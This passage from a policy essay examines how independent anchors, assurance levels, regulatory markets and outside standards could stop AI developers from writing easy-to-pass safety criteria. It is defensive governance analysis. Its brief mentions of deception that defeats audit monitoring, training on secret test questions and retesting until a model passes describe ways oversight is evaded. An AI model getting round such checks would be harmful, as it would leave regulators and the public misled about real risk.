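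Outsiders were also much better at finding problems when they could measure results. They could expose a weak model or plan by counting defaults or testing beef. Nobody had a similar measure of privacy at Facebook, where a journalist or a whistleblower had to reveal what the assessments had missed. Severe AI risk is even harder to measure, though regulators could test safeguards as the USDA tested beef.

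Firms also got around checks without breaking any rule. Supreme Beef went to court, Facebook replaced a control, and X replaced its auditor. Even a well-designed check may not last if the firm can remove it or the regulator lacks the authority to defend it.

These five cases come from very different industries, and some drew attention because of scandals and lawsuits, so they may make self-written yardsticks look worse than they usually are. The studies of pollution plans and bank models are the least affected by this because they compared many firms, but one is favorable to self-written yardsticks and the other is unfavorable.

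## What independent anchors do such audits need?

Audits against a developer's own safety framework need several independent anchors, because no single anchor stops the developer from writing criteria that are easy to pass. The developer can set a generous threshold, narrow the scope, use discretionary wording, keep control of how the criteria are interpreted, or change the criteria before a model fails them. The table shows what eight anchors would do about these problems.

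| Anchor | What it blocks | How a developer could still pass easily |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum contents with levels as well as topics | Narrow scope and generous thresholds | Choose a weak test for reaching the level |
| Wording precise enough to test | Discretionary wording | Make a precise promise that is easy to keep |
| Thresholds or tests from someone else | Generous thresholds | Argue that the test doesn't apply to a particular model |
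| An adequacy opinion beside the compliance opinion | Generous thresholds and narrow scope, if readers act on the opinion | Hire an undemanding auditor |
| An outside body that settles disputed wording | Self-serving interpretation | Write a clear but weak clause |
| Approval or notice before criteria change | Last-minute changes | Start with weak criteria |
| Tests that the auditor runs | Favourable test conditions and misleading records | Limit which models the auditor may test |
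| Published reports that state what the auditor didn't check | Nothing directly, but readers can see a narrow scope | Count on readers to look only at the conclusion |

### What the framework promises

California, New York and Illinois tell developers which topics to cover. A law could also set how well they must do on each one, as China does for some risks. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a Chinese technical standard for generative AI services. Developers must have at least 500 test questions that their model should refuse and at least 500 that it shouldn't. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second.

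An auditor could fail a company on those figures. But the developer assembles the questions, so it could make a level easy to meet by picking ones that its model already refuses. Hadfield and Clark add that nobody yet knows how the standard will affect the quality and cost of the systems. Steven Adler's proposal for minimum safety practices would also set levels, and the EU's Code of Practice sets a few.

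Precise wording is easier to achieve. Homewood and colleagues give the example of Google DeepMind's statement that it expects its security measures "to evolve substantially". They suggest that the company name the sources it will rely on for new information, the method for choosing which measures to adopt, and the person responsible for adopting them. They also suggest that reviewers list every commitment too vague to check, so that the company can clarify it in the next version.

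Developers are unlikely to volunteer much of this while the law penalises them for breaking promises but not for making vague ones, so the law or their customers would have to require it.

Someone other than the developer could set the threshold or write the test, much as the output floor in banking limits what a bank gains from using its own optimistic risk model. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's test questions without permission. Auditors could hide distinctive strings in the test questions, which would help them detect later whether a model had trained on those questions. They could also register what the audit is meant to find out, and the criteria for success, before they see any results.

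This anchor is expensive because somebody has to pay biologists to write good questions, keep them secret and replace them as models improve. If the outsider sets a bad limit, it affects every developer at once.

### Who judges the framework

An auditor could give two opinions in one report. Alder, the invented developer with the biology quiz, might receive these:

- "Alder complied with its framework in all material respects."
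- "The framework would not keep biological risk acceptably low, because a multiple-choice quiz can't show whether a model gives practical help in a laboratory."

Alder could no longer use the first opinion to suggest the opposite of the second. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover both a company's claims and its practices, and the FRONTIER Act would require adequacy reviews.

Experts don't agree on how much risk is acceptable, so two competent auditors could reach different conclusions. An auditor who reaches an unfavourable conclusion may also be sued. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors from liability if they act in good faith and follow best practice, but not if they are careless.

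An outside body could settle what a framework means. Before a release, Alder might ask it whether the limit of 70 applies to scores with web access, and the body could publish an answer within a week. This would have been useful when OpenAI called its safeguard requirement "ambiguous" after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for disagreements between auditors and companies, for example over access or redactions. The arbitrators could also settle disputes about wording, but they would need technical staff and the authority to make companies accept their answers.

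A simpler rule would be to interpret any ambiguity against the company. Courts often do this with contracts because the drafter could have been clearer. The rule would take almost no resources to apply and would give companies a reason to ask about unclear wording before they rely on it.

Braithwaite's scheme would go further by having the government approve a company's rules, and so any changes to them. Requiring only public notice of changes would be less burdensome. For example, a law could let a stricter rule take effect immediately and a weaker one only after 30 days. If Alder published a higher limit on 1 March, a model it released on 2 March would still have to meet the old one. But a developer that discovered a fault in its own test might have to keep using that test for a month, so the law would need an exception for urgent corrections.

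Audit results can also expire. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and to lapse when one of them changes materially. The company would warn the auditor about upcoming changes. Similarly, in aviation, a certified organisation must apply for an amendment if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

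### What the auditor tests and publishes

An auditor who runs Alder's quiz doesn't have to trust Alder's log of scores. To confirm that customers are using the version Alder tested, Brundage and colleagues propose comparing statistical signatures of the model's answers.

Developers worry that outsiders might leak their secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model inside protected hardware, so that neither side sees the other's confidential material. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials have so far involved only small models that aren't in commercial use.

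Finally, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor's report to state what the auditor left out and whether the reason was a lack of resources, irrelevance, or the company's refusal to give access. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do. The company could publish a summary instead of the full report if the auditor confirmed that it was fair.

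The auditor can also tell the public whether a developer's redactions are reasonable, as METR has done after reading the unredacted version of a developer's safety document. This takes little effort and would fill one of the gaps in the Illinois law.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much an auditor has personally checked and how much they are taking on trust. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

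| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | A particular system, with some internal documents | Differences between what the company documents and what it does |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Several systems without their safeguards, samples of logs, records of decisions, and staff from different teams | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, or deliberate concealment |
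| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception that defeats the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if people started investing heavily soon.

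Higher levels protect against what Brundage and colleagues call *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor is right about the part of a company they examined but wrong about the company as a whole. For example, the auditor might examine a well-protected public model while staff use a more dangerous one, or the company might relax a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window might cause harm once the company connects it to other software. A company could also secure its public service well but its model weights badly.

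Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use regulation and industry best practice as well as a company's own policies. This matters because a high level of assurance can't make up for weak criteria.

For now, though, auditors would rely mostly on the company's own policies for their criteria. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no widely accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing these systems, and that existing regulation contains few substantive standards. Until that changes, the main check on the company's criteria is the auditor's freedom to choose metrics and decide what counts as failure.

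### Three versions of a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of a voluntary review. A company can mix them, for example by choosing an ambitious reviewer and a minimalist approach to publication.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the four largest accounting firms | An accounting firm and a firm that tests AI models | An accounting firm and specialists in several fields |
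| Evidence | High-level material, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also written procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations, models and infrastructure |
| Yardstick | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A detailed list of specific controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | No delays | Some delays until it fixes a few key areas | Some delays until it fixes more key areas |
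| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Yearly | Yearly |

The minimalist version would provide very little assurance. The reviewer would compare vague promises with organisation charts, and the public would learn only that the review had happened. The company could also time the review to suit itself. Homewood and colleagues suggest this version as an affordable start, and think leading companies could manage either of the first two versions in their first review.

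The comprehensive version gives the reviewer much better evidence but still leaves the criteria largely to the company, which writes the list of controls before the review or hires a firm to write it. In one example, the goal is to keep the company's safety argument accurate after a model's release, and the controls include appointing two people to monitor the argument and holding a meeting after each release. Alder could do both and still have an inaccurate argument.

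The company also decides in advance which areas are important enough to delay a release, and can base that choice on the findings it agrees with. Someone else would still have to judge whether the framework is adequate.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark propose taking the choice of criteria away from developers. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which would set requirements, monitor the company and penalise violations.

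For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. One private regulator could analyse data from the cars to detect risky driving, while another could find a cheaper method. Companies could switch between regulators, and the government would check the accident rate and revoke the licences of regulators that failed to keep it below the maximum. The regulators are supposed to compete on cost and convenience rather than leniency, because they must all meet the government's standard. California's legislation on independent verification organisations also gives private bodies a role in checking AI developers.

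Hadfield and Clark propose that governments decide how safe is safe enough, because private companies lack the democratic authority to do so. Private regulators would write the detailed rules for AI, because governments lack the technical skill.

Regulatory markets work best when the government can measure the outcome. It can count car accidents, but it can't wait for AI catastrophes to find out which regulator was too lenient, so it would have to use a substitute, such as how often expert attackers get past a model's safeguards. Hadfield and Clark suggest this kind of adversarial testing as an early use of regulatory markets. Much of the difficulty of writing a good test would remain, but the developer would no longer be the one writing it.

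They also need enough customers to support several competing regulators. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so losing one as a customer could ruin a regulator. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be one of the companies buying these services.

### How accounting separates the roles

Accounting separates the jobs that an AI developer now combines. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes the accounting rules. Companies prepare their accounts under those rules, and audit firms check the accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created after the Enron accounting scandal, inspects the audit firms and can punish them.

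Brundage and colleagues propose a version of the PCAOB for AI. This non-profit would accredit auditors and inspect their work, sometimes by having a second auditor repeat an audit. The government would give final approval to its standards.

A PCAOB for AI would copy only half of the accounting model, since the PCAOB oversees how auditors work, while FASB decides what companies must report in their accounts. A PCAOB for AI could punish an auditor who failed to notice that Alder had skipped its quiz, but telling Alder that the quiz wasn't good enough would take a body more like FASB.

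### Objections to outside standards

One objection is that standards may be set too early. Brundage and colleagues point out that standards often take years to update, while AI can change within months, and that companies learn to satisfy a metric without achieving what it was meant to measure. They suggest that standards should fix the goals and let the methods change. For example, a standard might require a test to show whether a beginner gets practical help, but allow the test itself to be revised every few months.

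This objection also applies only to some of the anchors. Nobody needs to know how to measure biological risk before requiring notice of changes, settling arguments about wording, or publishing what an auditor didn't check. The objection is stronger against numerical limits on danger.

A legal floor can also do harm by leading careful developers to relax their limits. If Alder was planning to set its limit at 40 and the law allows 70, it may move to 70, reasoning that nobody can blame it for meeting the legal standard. But the floor also forces developers that would have chosen 95 to tighten their limits, and with catastrophic risks, the least careful developer may matter most. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that voluntary audits put the companies that pay for them at a disadvantage and leave the public exposed to those that don't. A floor does the least harm if it is strict and regulators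 tighten it regularly.

The industry may also capture whoever writes the standards. Hadfield and Clark cite a study by Mattli and Büthe, which found that industry groups submitted an average of 60% to 65% of the responses to FASB's consultations. At ISO, most members of the technical committees work for companies that will use the standards. ISO also charges outsiders to read its standards, and Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on the fourteen AI standards it had produced by the summer of 2022.

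Brundage and colleagues would reduce this risk by drawing much of the oversight body's board from outside AI and auditing, using several sources of funding, and involving more than one government. Hadfield and Clark don't think better procedures are enough when a standard involves a choice of values. They contrast rules to stop steamboat boilers from exploding, which everybody wanted, with rules on what counts as discrimination by an AI system, which people dispute.

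Severe AI risks raise both technical and political questions. Almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help kill thousands of people, so engineers and biologists can reasonably design the test for that. But people disagree about how many benefits to give up for a small reduction in the chance of a disaster, and a government should make that choice.

Finally, there may be too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluations of leading AI models at the end of 2025. Accounting firms have little experience with these models, and evaluation firms have little experience with auditing. Many experts also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would let them contribute to an audit if they disclosed their shares, but not lead it.

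Teams drawn from several firms, training for academic researchers and formal accreditation would help. The authors think there could soon be enough auditors to cover most leading developers at the lower assurance levels. If legislators demanded more than that, auditors might meet the deadlines by doing worse work.

### When the criteria are sound and the audits are not

Even a perfect standard doesn't help if the auditor has a reason to lie. In the Indian state of Gujarat, regulators set legal pollution limits that industrial plants couldn't change, but the plants hired and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this system in a two-year experiment.

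Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually did. So more than half of the plants they cleared were over the limit. Auditors tended to report emissions just below it.

The researchers changed how audits worked at some randomly chosen plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common pool, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

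Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a plant met the limit when it didn't. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a typical plant to around the 42nd percentile for emissions.

This is stronger evidence than the studies of ISO 14001 certification, because Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned plants to the new system. However, they changed several things at once, so the overall result doesn't show how much each change mattered.

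Repeat checks would suit some parts of an AI audit better than others. A second evaluator can rerun Alder's quiz, just as a second technician can measure the smoke from the same chimney. But repeat checks need a fixed standard, so they can't settle what counts as "meaningful" help to novices.

Changing who pays would be easier. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a pool run by a regulator, and a levy on the industry as alternatives to having developers pay their own auditors. They call for research on which would work best and want progress by the end of 2026. Financial auditing usually guards against dependence on one client with a warning threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but this may not work for AI because there are so few clients.

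### Rewriting a vague clause

Suppose Alder's framework contains this clause: "Alder may consult outside experts and will take appropriate precautions before releasing models with significant biological capabilities." An auditor would struggle to find a breach of it. The next table closes its loopholes one at a time.

| Change | What the clause now says | How Alder could still pass easily |
|---|---|---|
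| Turn the permission into a duty | "Alder will test every model's biological capabilities before release." | Let its own staff use an untested model for months |
| Specify the version and the time | "Alder will test each version before anyone outside the test team uses it." | Ignore the result |
| Add a limit and a consequence | "Nobody outside the test team may use a version that scores above 70 out of 100." | Write easy questions, or repeat the test until the version passes |
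| Give the test to an outsider | "An independent laboratory will write the questions, keep them secret and run the test three times, with web access and new questions each time. The highest score counts." | Rely on a limit that is too high |
| Give the limit to an outsider | "The limit is the one published by the regulator's panel of biologists." | Dispute what the clause means, or replace it |
| Control interpretation and changes | "An outside arbitrator will settle disputes about this clause. Any weaker version takes effect 30 days after publication." | Hide the evidence |
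| Secure the evidence | "The laboratory will send every result directly to the auditor, who may repeat the test on the version in use." | Influence the laboratory, the panel or the auditor |

The rule about the highest score keeps Alder from retaking the test until its model passes by luck. Suppose a model can answer 75% of all the questions the laboratory might ask, and the limit is 70. On a test of 100 random questions, it has about a 15% chance of scoring 70 or less. If Alder could take the test up to three times and keep any pass, the model's chance of passing would rise to about 38%. If the highest of three scores counts, the chance falls to about 0.3%.

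The new clause also has drawbacks for Alder, which has to pay for the laboratory, wait for the results before its own engineers can use a model, and accept a limit it might consider foolish. It would probably not write such a clause voluntarily unless its competitors had to do the same.

Suppose the panel sets the limit at 60. Alder's next model scores 57, 63 and 59, and Alder releases it, arguing that the average is below 60. Under the original clause, the auditor would have had to accept that Alder had taken "appropriate precautions". Under the new clause, the highest score counts, so the auditor has to report a breach.
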